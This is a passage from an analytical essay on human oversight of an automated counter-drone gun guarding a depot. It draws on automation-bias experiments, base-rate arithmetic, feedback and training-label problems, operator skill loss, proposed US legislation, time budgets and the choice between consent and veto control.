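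Stated trust doesn't explain why the cadets did better. Their average score on the trust scale was slightly higher than the public's (0.61 compared with 0.59), yet they changed their answers much less often. They were more excited about AI than the public was, but less inclined to believe it was more accurate than people.

The cadets were also more sensitive to how the adviser was described. They changed 8.5% of their answers when they read that it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. (The paper's tables give higher overall rates of switching than its text, so the exact sizes are uncertain.) Paying attention to testing is generally sensible, but it couldn't have helped the cadets here because the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right.

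Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' lower error rate, though they concede that they can't prove it. Skill at the task seems at least as likely an explanation. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer his own answer to the machine's. The gap in error rates remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. In the same analysis, a participant's background in AI did not predict errors, which counts against the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

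The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were mostly men and more likely to study science or engineering. The public respondents came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did. American university students surveyed in 2025 would have been a better comparison.

### Retargeting Tomahawk missiles

An older experiment used an interface closer to a real weapon's. The US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, with as many as 128 missiles in a single strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied how much the software should help an operator pick a missile for a newly discovered target.

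Sixty-four engineering students trained for an hour and a half, took a test on the symbols, and were each given two problems on paper. Both problems came with a table of the missiles that could still reach the new target and the time left to redirect each one. In one problem, the table also had icons ranking the missiles. For half the students, the ranking algorithm's recommendation was wrong because it could not take some of the intelligence into account.

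The students decided significantly faster with the ranking but were not significantly more accurate. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. This suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it, as Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge. A problem where the ranking was wrong also required students to weigh an extra piece of intelligence, so it may have been harder anyway.

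Unlike the aircraft surveys, this experiment led directly to a design decision. Cummings and Guerlain dropped the ranking from their next prototype but kept the software that finds which missiles can reach a target, since nobody could search through 128 of them by hand in time. The depot gun could likewise show which tracks are within range and leave the operator to identify them. But the operator would then lose the help of a classifier that is usually right, and would probably take longer over every track.

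### From students to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn argue that a public sample is suitable because identifying aircraft from a simple guide requires no military background, and relatively junior personnel would do the job in practice. But West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as other young people, which suggests that it matters who takes part. Cadets, as future officers, are not typical operators either. An enlisted soldier at the depot might have less education but far more hours on the actual gun.

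The surveys could also underestimate automation bias in a gun under veto control. Participants who ignored the advice kept their original answers, so bad advice didn't affect them. At the depot, the gun fires if the operator does nothing, so an inattentive operator lets it fire even when the machine is wrong. The surveys also couldn't measure how often people miss something because a machine fails to report it, since participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

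Another difference is that the advice in the surveys was right about half the time, and no sensible developer would field a classifier that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Crews with a reliable weapon may therefore be more vulnerable to its rare mistakes than survey participants were to bad advice. However, crews can learn how their weapon fails over several months, may have colleagues to correct them, and know that a mistake could kill someone.

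Some evidence suggests that professional training doesn't make people immune to trusting a computer too much. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was trained. Cummings and Guerlain also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Accurate advice from a computer improved the pilots' performance, but those who received wrong advice did worse than pilots with no computer.

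These experiments are good evidence that people follow bad advice they could have checked, and that the same person can express doubts about a machine and still rely on it. But they are a poor guide to how often a particular crew will do so, which is why the 8% and 18% figures don't belong in the formula for the depot's own drones.

### The same flag in two settings

Even a perfectly attentive operator can't decide how far to rely on the gun from its accuracy alone. The operator also needs to know what share of the tracks are hostile, which statisticians call the base rate.

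Suppose that the gun flags 95% of hostile tracks and 5% of all others. In a quiet month, 20 of the depot's 1,000 tracks are hostile. The gun flags 19 of them, along with 49 of the 980 harmless tracks. Only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28%, are right. During a major attack, 500 of 1,000 tracks are hostile. The gun then flags 475 hostile tracks and 25 harmless ones, so 95% of its flags are right. In general, if $h$ is the share of tracks that are hostile, the chance that a flag is right is

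$$\frac{0.95h}{0.95h + 0.05(1-h)}$$

The gun classifies 950 of the 1,000 tracks correctly in each setting, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. An operator who took that to mean that 95% of flags were right would greatly overestimate their reliability in the quiet month.

Now suppose that operators override 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones.

| | Quiet month | Major attack |
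|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | 20 | 500 |
| Right flags | 19 | 475 |
| Wrong flags | 49 | 25 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 95% |
| Wrong engagements after overrides | about 20 | 10 |
| Flagged hostile tracks that operators release | about 2 | about 48 |

In the quiet month, the operators prevent about 29 wrong engagements and release only about two hostile drones. Their help is clearly worthwhile, although more than half of the remaining engagements are mistakes. In the attack, the same operators with the same skill prevent 15 wrong engagements and release about 48 hostile drones, or roughly three for every mistake they prevent. That might be acceptable if the harmless tracks were light aircraft with people aboard, but not if they were birds.

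A harmless track has the same 2% chance of being shot at in both settings, because the gun flags 5% of harmless tracks and the operators fail to override 40% of those flags. The number of hostile drones that operators release differs much more between the settings. Calibrated reliance therefore means accepting more flags during an attack and checking more in a quiet month, even though the display looks the same.

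Operators' trust could easily become misplaced after training. If half the tracks in every exercise are hostile, to keep the crew from getting bored, the crew will learn that 95% of the system's flags are right. If they are then posted to a depot where hostile tracks are much rarer, only 28% of flags will be right. They will trust the system too much there because nobody will have taught them to adjust the level of trust that was accurate in training.

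### Remedies and their costs

Teaching operators about the machine's errors is the most popular remedy. Kahn and colleagues recommend, with good reason, standards for what users must understand about a system. But a warning that the machine makes mistakes is not enough. Skitka gave her participants such a warning, and nearly all of them still followed at least one wrong instruction.

Training that only makes operators more suspicious leads them to reject more right flags as well as more wrong ones. Suppose that after a course they override 80% of wrong flags but also 20% of right ones. In the quiet month, wrong engagements fall from about 20 to 10, and the number of hostile drones they release rises from about two to four. In the attack, they prevent five more wrong engagements but release about 48 more hostile drones. A better course would teach operators which flags to doubt, so that they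 catch more of the wrong ones without rejecting more of the right ones. At the depot, that might mean checking the flight schedule whenever a flagged track is on the inspection drones' route, though this takes time.

Another remedy is to show the operator how likely each flag is to be right, using a number that accounts for the base rate. If the developers calculated it from test data in which half the tracks were hostile, the screen will show 95% beside flags that are right 28% of the time. If they adjust it for a quiet month and a major attack then begins, the screen will show 28% beside flags that are right 95% of the time, and operators may let the attackers through. Somebody therefore has to update the base rate promptly as the threat changes. Operators may be swayed by the number even when it is wrong, since the word "tested" affected the cadets' answers even though it had nothing to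 do with whether the advice was right.

The out-of-the-loop problem is one reason to ask operators for their own judgment before they see the machine's advice. The aircraft experiments did not test this remedy, since every participant answered before seeing the advice. It is also hard to arrange, because if the gun prompts operators only about the tracks it has flagged, the prompt itself reveals the flag. Having operators judge all 1,000 tracks would avoid this, but at 10 seconds each it would take nearly three hours, compared with about 11 minutes for the 68 flags of the quiet month.

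A compromise would be to mix the 68 flagged tracks with 68 unflagged ones, which would take about 23 minutes in total. This would hide which tracks were flagged and occasionally reveal a drone the gun had missed, although the chance of including the one missed drone among the 932 unflagged tracks is only about 7%. During a major attack, the 500 flagged tracks alone would take 83 minutes, so the depot would probably have to abandon the procedure when the attack began. Operators may also be reluctant to change an answer they have already given. If they have called a hostile drone a bird, a correct flag shown afterwards may not persuade them.

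## How feedback changes operators over time

Most experiments on trust last an hour or two, but the depot's crew will work with the same gun for months. What the operators learn after each decision will shape the next one. Some feedback arrives within seconds, when the gun acknowledges a command. Over weeks, the crew learns what became of the tracks it shot at or let go. Over years, the army collects incident reports, redesigns the gun and retrains its operators.

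### Seconds: acknowledging a command

When the operator presses stop, the screen could confirm that the console registered the press, that the command reached the gun, or that the gun has stopped. Only the last means that the stop worked. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania relied on a panel light that went out when the control system sent a relief valve the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours while the operators believed it was shut.

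Delayed feedback can also lead operators to cancel their own commands. Suppose the gun takes two seconds to confirm a stop, and the operator, seeing no response after one second, presses the button again. If the button is a toggle, the second press cancels the first. It would be safer to have separate controls for stopping and resuming, and to show "stop sent" at once and "gun stopped" only when a sensor on the gun confirms it. If no confirmation arrives, the screen has to show that too, or the operator won't be able to tell a broken link from a lull in activity.

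### Weeks: finding out what the target was

Over weeks, operators could learn which of their judgments were right, but in combat the evidence they get depends on what they decided. If an operator decides not to fire on a tracked object and it flies away, nobody may ever identify it. If the gun destroys the object, the wreckage may burn or fall outside the fence, and the log may record it as a hostile drone only because the gun fired at it.

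Operators will learn most about mistakes with visible consequences, and may wrongly conclude that other kinds are rare. If the gun shoots down one of the depot's inspection drones, the inspection team will notice that afternoon, and a released drone that bombs a fuel tank is also hard to miss. But nobody may notice a dead bird, or a released drone that photographed the tanks and flew away.

The quiet month from the earlier example shows how much the log can overstate the share of engagements that were correct. The gun flagged 68 tracks, of which 19 were hostile. After the operators' overrides, it engaged about 37, of which 17 were hostile and 20 were not. If investigators can identify a third of the 20 harmless objects from their wreckage and log everything else as hostile, they will find about seven mistakes. The log will then show 30 of the 37 engagements (81%) as correct, when only 17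 (46%) were.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the army claimed that Patriot had succeeded in more than 70% of engagements in Saudi Arabia and more than 40% in Israel. In 1992 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The other interceptions didn't necessarily fail, since in many cases nobody had collected the data to tell. According to Hawley, Patriot's apparent success led the army to rely on its automatic mode.

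### Acceptance rates and training labels

A developer who can't find out what the targets were may be tempted to use the acceptance rate, the share of flags that operators approve, because it is available immediately. If $a$ is the share of flags that are right, and operators override a share $r$ of the right flags and $q$ of the wrong ones, the acceptance rate is

$$A = a(1-r) + (1-a)(1-q)$$

In the quiet month, operators accepted 54% of the flags, although only 28% were right. During the major attack, the same operators would accept about 88%, although 95% were right. The acceptance rate therefore overstated the classifier's accuracy in the quiet month and would understate it during the attack. If operators in the quiet month stopped checking flags, the rate would rise to 100% even though the classifier was no more accurate. A manager could easily mistake the operators' growing carelessness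 for an improvement in the software.

The mistake becomes harder to undo if the developer uses the approvals to train the next version. Of the 37 tracks that operators approved in the quiet month, 20 were harmless, so more than half of the new "hostile" examples would be mislabeled. If many of them were inspection drones on their usual route home, the new classifier would give such drones higher hostility scores, which operators would probably question less. A test that used the same approvals as its answer key would not detect the problem, because it would measure agreement with the operators.

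Veto control makes this worse. If the developer treats silence as approval, an operator who was looking away labels a training example without having judged it. If the developer assumes that the 932 tracks the gun never flagged were all harmless, the one hostile drone among them is labelled harmless in the training data.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, recommends that people review feedback data before developers use it for updates. It also warns against applying lessons from one context directly to another. These recommendations come from 49 practitioners and researchers, not from experiments, but the arithmetic above supports reviewing the data. At the depot, a reviewer could accept a label only when flight logs, radio identification or wreckage supported it, and mark the rest "unknown".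 The sample would still be skewed, because wreckage comes only from objects that the gun hit and that fell where someone could find them.

### Habituation and false alarms

Operators can also stop checking because the machine has been behaving predictably. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated routine watched for engine faults. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every 10 minutes for others. Those with constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults that the routine missed, compared with about 82% for the others. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch for faults, they caught nearly all of them. An operator at the depot who also answers the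 radio and steers the camera is therefore probably at greater risk than one who only supervises the gun.

People miss rare events more often even without automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. By analogy, operators may become worse at spotting the classifier's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer, though checking a label against a flight schedule is a different task from searching an image for a tool.

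Frequent false alarms can make people respond to warnings less often and more slowly. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton studied people who had to respond to alarms while doing another task, when 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms instead of responding to all or none. In another experiment that year, Getty and colleagues found that people responded more slowly to warnings when fewer of them were true.

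Matching is a poor strategy for operators who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If the depot's operators approved a random 28% of the quiet month's flags, the gun would engage 19 tracks, but only about five would be hostile, and the other 14 hostile drones it had flagged would get through.

That calculation assumes consent control, where an operator who is tired of false alarms and ignores them lets attackers through. Under veto control, the same operator lets the gun fire at whatever caused the alarm, such as an inspection drone. A crew that switches between the modes could carry the habit over.

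Experienced professionals don't always become less responsive to alarms. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Although 45% of the alerts were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or respond more slowly. They had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded because they were following the traffic themselves. The depot's operators would have that protection only if they monitored the airspace themselves instead of waiting for the gun to alert them.

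### Software updates

An operator can spend months learning where the gun makes mistakes and lose much of the benefit overnight. Suppose the depot's own drones make 1,000 flights, and the classifier labels 50 of them hostile. Forty of those mistakes happen near a radio mast, where the operators have learned to double-check. They stop the gun in 36 of those 40 cases but in only two of the other 10, so the depot loses 12 drones.

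An update then cuts the number of wrong labels from 50 to 30 but scatters them across places where nobody expects trouble, so the crew's mental model, which was correct before the update, no longer is. If the operators catch one wrong label in five, the depot loses 24 of its own drones. In the formula for those drones, $e$ has fallen from 5% to 3%, but $m$, the chance that the gun fires after a wrong label, has risen from 24% to 80%.

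In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues showed that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse if it introduces errors where people had learned to trust the old version. They proposed penalising the new version during training for mistakes on cases that the old one got right. Developers might have to give up some accuracy to do this, but that could be worthwhile on a weapon with an experienced crew.

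The AutoPractices Project recommends adapting training whenever a system changes, and suggests that an interface is easier to predict if it does not constantly change. U.S. Senator Kelly's bill S.4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require "continuous retraining tied to software updates and system changes". That retraining would be useful only if it included the tracks on which the old and new versions give different results. Telling the depot's operators that the update "improves accuracy by 40%" would encourage them to relax just when their old habits had stopped working.

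### Loss of manual skill

Operators who rarely identify a track unaided may become worse at it, which matters when jamming or a fault makes the classifier unavailable. The best evidence comes from other professions. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. If the depot's operators lost skills in the same way, they could still aim the camera but would be slower to work out what was in the picture.

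In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced an AI aid for finding polyps. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided procedures in the three months before, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the aid caused the fall, skills can decline in much less time than a typical military posting lasts.

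A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Kelly, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require the Pentagon to begin assessing how AI use affects soldiers' skills by August 1, 2027. Researchers would measure people's performance before they used an AI system, during routine use and after they lost access to it, and how long they then took to recover. The assessment would also have to identify the jobs most prone to skill loss and look for overreliance and misplaced confidence in a system's output.

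This is a good design, because comparing crews who happen to have AI with crews who don't would mix the effect of the machine with differences between the crews. But the schedule is tight. A first report is due within a year of enactment, so if the bill became law in December 2026, researchers who started on the last permitted day would have about four months to produce preliminary findings. The longer studies are due after three years. A baseline is also hard to get for recruits who have used a classifier since their first day. A study that looked only for decline could miss them, because they never had the skill to lose.

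The bill requires the Pentagon to assess skills and recommend changes, but not to make them. The U.S. Senate text of S.4682 goes further by requiring regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets, assess threats and carry out engagements manually. At the depot, testers could hide the labels for part of an exercise and compare the operator's answers with the drones' known identities.

### Years: incident reports

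Warnings from operators and engineers can take years to change a weapon, if they change it at all. For example, an Aegis engineer pushed for a climb-or-descend indicator more than a decade before the *Vincennes* disaster. Near misses are especially likely to go unreported, because when an operator stops the gun in time, there is no wreckage and the operator has little reason to file a report.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme, then brought in NASA to run it in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their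 licences.

S.4682 would create a central repository for incidents involving autonomous weapons and military AI, and would require the secretary of defense to model it on aviation reporting "to the extent practicable". The repository would cover malfunctions, near misses and failures of human-machine interaction. A separate channel would let operators report concerns about a weapon's reliability or interface "without fear of reprisal".

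| | S.4682 | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The secretary of defense | NASA, which does not discipline pilots |
| Reporting | Required for incidents; a separate channel for operators' concerns | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | No rule on anonymity | NASA removes it |
| Protection | No reprisal for raising concerns | The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within 10 days, but not for crimes or accidents |
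| Who sees the findings | The department, with classified briefings for Congress | The public, through a database |

The bill's protection from reprisal would cover an operator's report, but not the mistake that led to it. An operator who approves a shot at an inspection drone because two symbols look alike, and then reports the symbols, could still be punished for the shot. A pilot who reported a comparable slip could often avoid a penalty. The Pentagon could add immunity and anonymity when it writes the procedures, although anonymity would be hard to preserve if only four people work at the depot's screen.

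The repository could also receive too many reports. The bill requires one whenever a weapon selects a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fires. On a broad reading, each of the 49 wrong flags in the quiet month would need a report. Busy operators would probably start skipping reports, so the gun should log these cases automatically and operators should explain only the ones they found confusing. S.4682 already calls for records of target selection and operator actions. The AutoPractices Project proposes a counterpart to an aircraft's "black box" that would also record events from the viewpoint of the people involved. Analysts would also need the number of tracks and hours of operation, since a gun might have many reports only because its crew uses it often.

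The repository in the Senate committee's defence bill would also track near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes the House version, passed in July, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development through operation. As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

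### Operators as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes having operators work with one system for much longer. He compares an opaque AI to a military dog. A dog's handler can't see how the animal reaches a decision but has worked with it long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more than transparency, and that operators should start building it while developers are still training the AI.

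Under Wood's proposal, the depot's future operators would see the classifier's training data, watch its early mistakes and try to fool it. They would then decide when it was safe to use the gun. Afterwards they would help technicians diagnose the classifier's failures and have a say in how to retrain it. He expects them to develop "gut feelings" that work faster than reading an explanation.

Involving handlers early is the most convincing part. In training, somebody knows what each object was, so handlers would get accurate feedback, which combat seldom provides. They would also learn about mistakes in conditions they might not meet for months at the depot, such as heavy snow.

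The case for gut feelings is weaker. Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only in a fairly regular environment whose patterns people have had a chance to learn. A handler who never finds out what most of the targets were could become more confident without becoming more accurate. Wood concedes part of this in a footnote, noting that pet owners are not always good at predicting their animals' behaviour and that handlers will need some technical knowledge.

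He also identifies limits to the analogy. A fault in networked software can spread across many weapons at once, whereas one dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. As a remedy, he suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating the hardware as replaceable, but an update can change the software, and the handler then has to get to know it again.

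Wood calls his proposal a sketch and leaves its considerable institutional problems to others. A gun that runs all week needs someone at the screen for 168 hours, so the depot would have to train at least five handlers, each working 40 hours a week. Armies often buy software after its developers have finished training it, and early reassignments like those Hawley criticised in Patriot units would separate handlers from their systems. Wood would also hold handlers responsible for what their systems do. This would give them a strong reason to be careful but, without the kind of immunity that pilots have, also a reason not to report near misses.

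## How the time available limits human judgment

Wood's handlers would have months to get to know the depot gun but only seconds to use that knowledge in an attack. The gun also needs some of those seconds to detect, classify and shoot.

### The time budget

Suppose an attacking drone flies straight at the depot at 40 metres per second. The radar detects it at 2,000 metres, and the gun has to hit it before it gets closer than 500 metres. The drone covers those 1,500 metres in 37.5 seconds, and the machine uses 10 of them.

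| Stage | Seconds | Drone's distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the radar confirms a track | 2 | 1,920 m |
| Classification: the software labels it hostile | 3 | 1,800 m |
| Display: the alert and camera picture appear | 1 | 1,760 m |
| Human judgment | 27.5 | 660 m |
| Command: the operator's decision reaches the gun | 1 | 620 m |
| Weapon response: the gun aims, fires and hits | 3 | 500 m |

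If the operator needs 9 seconds to read an alert, look at the picture and check the flight schedule, 27.5 seconds are enough to judge three tracks. In general, the number of tracks that an operator can judge when they arrive together is

$$n = \frac{(D-d)/v - t_m}{t_h}$$

rounded down, where $D$ is the distance at detection, $d$ the distance by which the gun must hit, $v$ the drones' speed, $t_m$ the machine's time and $t_h$ the operator's time per track.

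Drones flying at 80 metres per second would leave the operator only 8.75 seconds for judgment, which is too short to finish even one track. Detecting the slower drones at 2,400 metres would add 10 seconds, enough to judge a fourth track. Halving the classification time would save 1.5 seconds, not enough for another track. The operator may also spend 9 seconds finding out that a track is a bird.

The time each judgment takes also varies around the 9-second average. Suppose half of all tracks take 5 seconds and half take 13. The average is still 9, but the operator misses the deadline for three tracks whenever at least two are slow, which happens half the time.

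Real judgment times may vary even more. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that people took an average of 81.5 seconds to solve problems with simulated unmanned aircraft, with a standard deviation of 57.6 seconds, or 71% of the average. If judgment times at the depot have the same relative spread and follow a gamma distribution, which allows for a few very slow decisions, the operator will finish three tracks in time in about 57% of attacks. To finish three in 90% of attacks, the operator would need about 42 seconds, so the radar would have to detect the drones roughly 570 metres farther out.

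These percentages are only illustrative, because replanning an aircraft's mission is a different task from identifying a drone. They also depend on the assumption that one slow judgment doesn't make the next more likely to be slow. A tired operator may be slow on every track, which would make the worst attacks worse.

### Consent and veto control when eight drones arrive

Suppose that eight flagged tracks arrive together and the operator has time to judge only three. Under consent control, the gun does not engage the other five. Under veto control, it can engage them even though nobody has examined them.

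Veto control also affects which drones the gun shoots first. If the gun takes 3 seconds per target and can engage only one at a time, it needs 24 seconds for all eight and must start within 13.5 seconds of detection, when the operator is still judging the first track. To leave time for all three judgments, the gun has to begin with the drones that nobody has looked at.

The better choice depends on what the five unexamined objects are. In the earlier example of a major attack, 95% of the gun's flags were right. On average, then, consent control would let 4.75 hostile drones through, and veto control would shoot at 0.25 harmless objects. In the quiet month only 28% of flags were right, so the five would include about 1.4 hostile drones and 3.6 harmless objects. If $a$ is the share of flags that are right, veto control does less expected harm when

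$$\frac{\text{harm from one wrong shot}}{\text{harm from one missed attacker}} < \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is 19 during the attack and about 0.39 in the quiet month. If the harmless objects are birds, veto control could easily be better in both settings. If they might be light aircraft with people aboard, it could be worse even during an attack. But eight flags that appear together are probably one raid or one flock rather than a random mixture, and an operator who can tell which will learn more than they could from the average alone.

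Experiments comparing consent control with veto control have had mixed results. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) reviews studies by Ruff and colleagues in which one person controlled up to four simulated unmanned aircraft. Consent control produced better performance, situation awareness and trust than veto control. But other research in the review found that veto control could improve performance when operators were scheduling and carrying out tasks for several aircraft, and that performance under consent control could fall sharply as workload grew.

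One possible explanation is that consent control works well until approvals start to queue. Ruff's participants had at most four aircraft, while the depot's operator has eight tracks and time for only three. If this explanation is right, the results favour consent control for the depot on most days but don't settle what to do in a mass attack.

Consent control also doesn't guarantee careful judgment. The review describes a system, tested with four, six and eight armed aircraft, in which operators could accept, reject or replace the software's plans. The software's proposals were usually correct, and operators got used to accepting them. At higher levels of automation, the aircraft attacked more objects that were not targets. The designers settled on a limit of four aircraft.

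### How many systems one person can supervise

An army short of operators might want one person to supervise several guns. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out. Neglect time, $N$, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time, $I$, is how long the operator then needs to put it right. The estimate is

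$$F = \frac{N}{I} + 1$$

Suppose each gun can run for 45 seconds before it needs another 9-second judgment. The operator can attend to five other guns while the first runs alone, so the fan-out, or the number of guns one operator can handle, is 45/9 + 1 = 6.

The estimate assumes that the guns are alike and independent, that they need attention at evenly spaced times, and that the operator notices each need immediately and switches to it without losing time. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction also takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing.

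A mass attack violates the assumption of even spacing. If a drone approaches each of the six guns at the same moment, the operator can't start on the sixth for 45 seconds, and by then its 27.5 seconds will have run out. Even without a mass attack, six guns would keep the operator busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people's performance got significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit the operator at the depot to four guns.

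They also added waiting time, $W$, to the formula:

$$F = \frac{N}{I+W} + 1$$

If a gun waits 9 seconds on average for the operator's attention, the number of guns one operator can handle (the fan-out) falls from 6 to 3.5, or three in practice.

Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting for an operator matters by having 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Each participant used one of four interface designs, ranging from a simple table of times to veto control, which gave them 30 seconds to stop each arming or firing. Counting the time aircraft spent waiting lowered the predicted number that one person could control by 36% under veto control and by up to 67% with the other designs. Most of the waiting occurred because participants didn't realise that an aircraft needed them, so teaching them to decide faster would not have prevented it.

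One design warned participants of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Under the heavier workload, they became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. Only three people used each design, so the percentages are rough, but a tool that kept recommending a better order for the alerts could distract an operator at the depot in the same way.

Some newer estimates are much higher. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites field studies from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of various types. The supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Supervising a swarm can mean setting goals for groups of robots, which takes much less time per robot than deciding whether each of 100 objects is hostile.

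How quickly the number of drones changes may matter too. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 2026) showed 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. They were less accurate when a clip had eight more drones than the one before than when the number stayed the same. Changes of two made little difference. A mass attack is a sudden jump of this kind, so an operator may be least accurate just as it begins.

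The evidence is preliminary because the paper gives error bars but no significance tests, and spotting a missing dot differs from identifying a target. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers might use large changes in the number of items to "shock" operators out of the strain left by earlier work. Their accuracy results are a good reason not to try this on a weapon by adding tracks.

### The case for supervised autonomy in a mass attack

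If one operator can judge only three of eight drones in time, the depot could use three operators, each with a screen. Together they could judge all eight, but under consent control the gun would have to wait for the first approvals. It could start firing 16 seconds after detection and would reach only seven drones by the deadline. Staffing three screens all week would also take about 13 people working 40 hours each.

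The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that Ukraine's frontline units have 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some have as little as 30%. The article describes the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. It argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more civilian and military casualties than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second under rules set in advance.

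The depot calculation supports this argument when most of the objects are attacking drones and few friendly aircraft are nearby. But the article is an opinion piece that gives no figures for how many drones the Octopus has destroyed or how often it has hit the wrong object. It doesn't establish that the Octopus saves lives on balance, or that the same design would be safe near an airport.

The article is more cautious about attacks on ground targets. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets, and the article discusses when that validation stops being a real check. At 9 seconds each, one analyst could get through 12,000 targets in 30 hours. At five minutes each, the work would take 1,000 hours, or 25 analysts working 40 hours a week. Unless Ukraine discloses how many analysts it has and how long they spend on each target, outsiders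 can't tell from the number of targets whether people are really checking them.

The US military has begun to plan for a similar change. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions a move from the current practice, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This resembles a move from consent to veto control. The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

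These passages are in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they are better read as a forecast than as permission to field anything. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon has not released the document, so outsiders can't check the quotations in context.

The doctrine also covers far more than air defence. It describes how American forces decide what to attack, and some of those decisions can take hours or days. The need for speed is a good reason to fire automatically at a drone 30 seconds away, but a much weaker reason to let software start an attack on a building that will still be there the next day.

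### Whether supervision at these speeds is nominal

Critics reply that a person who watches a machine act within seconds is supervising it in name only. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in a 2026 policy paper that short deadlines and automation bias lead supervisors to rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. It wants Congress to guarantee at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and the rule would not cover defensive systems that must act faster.

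ARI chose 5 seconds because, it writes, people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation and gain little after about 7. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on aids for identifying friends and enemies in combat. The driving study is a doubtful guide for the depot because the deciding evidence there may be in a flight schedule, not in the scene in front of the operator.

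Congress would also have to specify what the 5 seconds apply to. If eight tracks appear together and each starts its own 5-second countdown, the operator has about 0.6 seconds per track. A minimum time for each judgment would prevent this, but the gun could then engage no more drones than under consent control. The exclusion for defensive systems avoids the problem by exempting weapons like the depot gun, so the rule would mostly affect weapons whose operators already have more time. It could still be useful there, because it would stop developers from removing that time merely to make the weapon faster.

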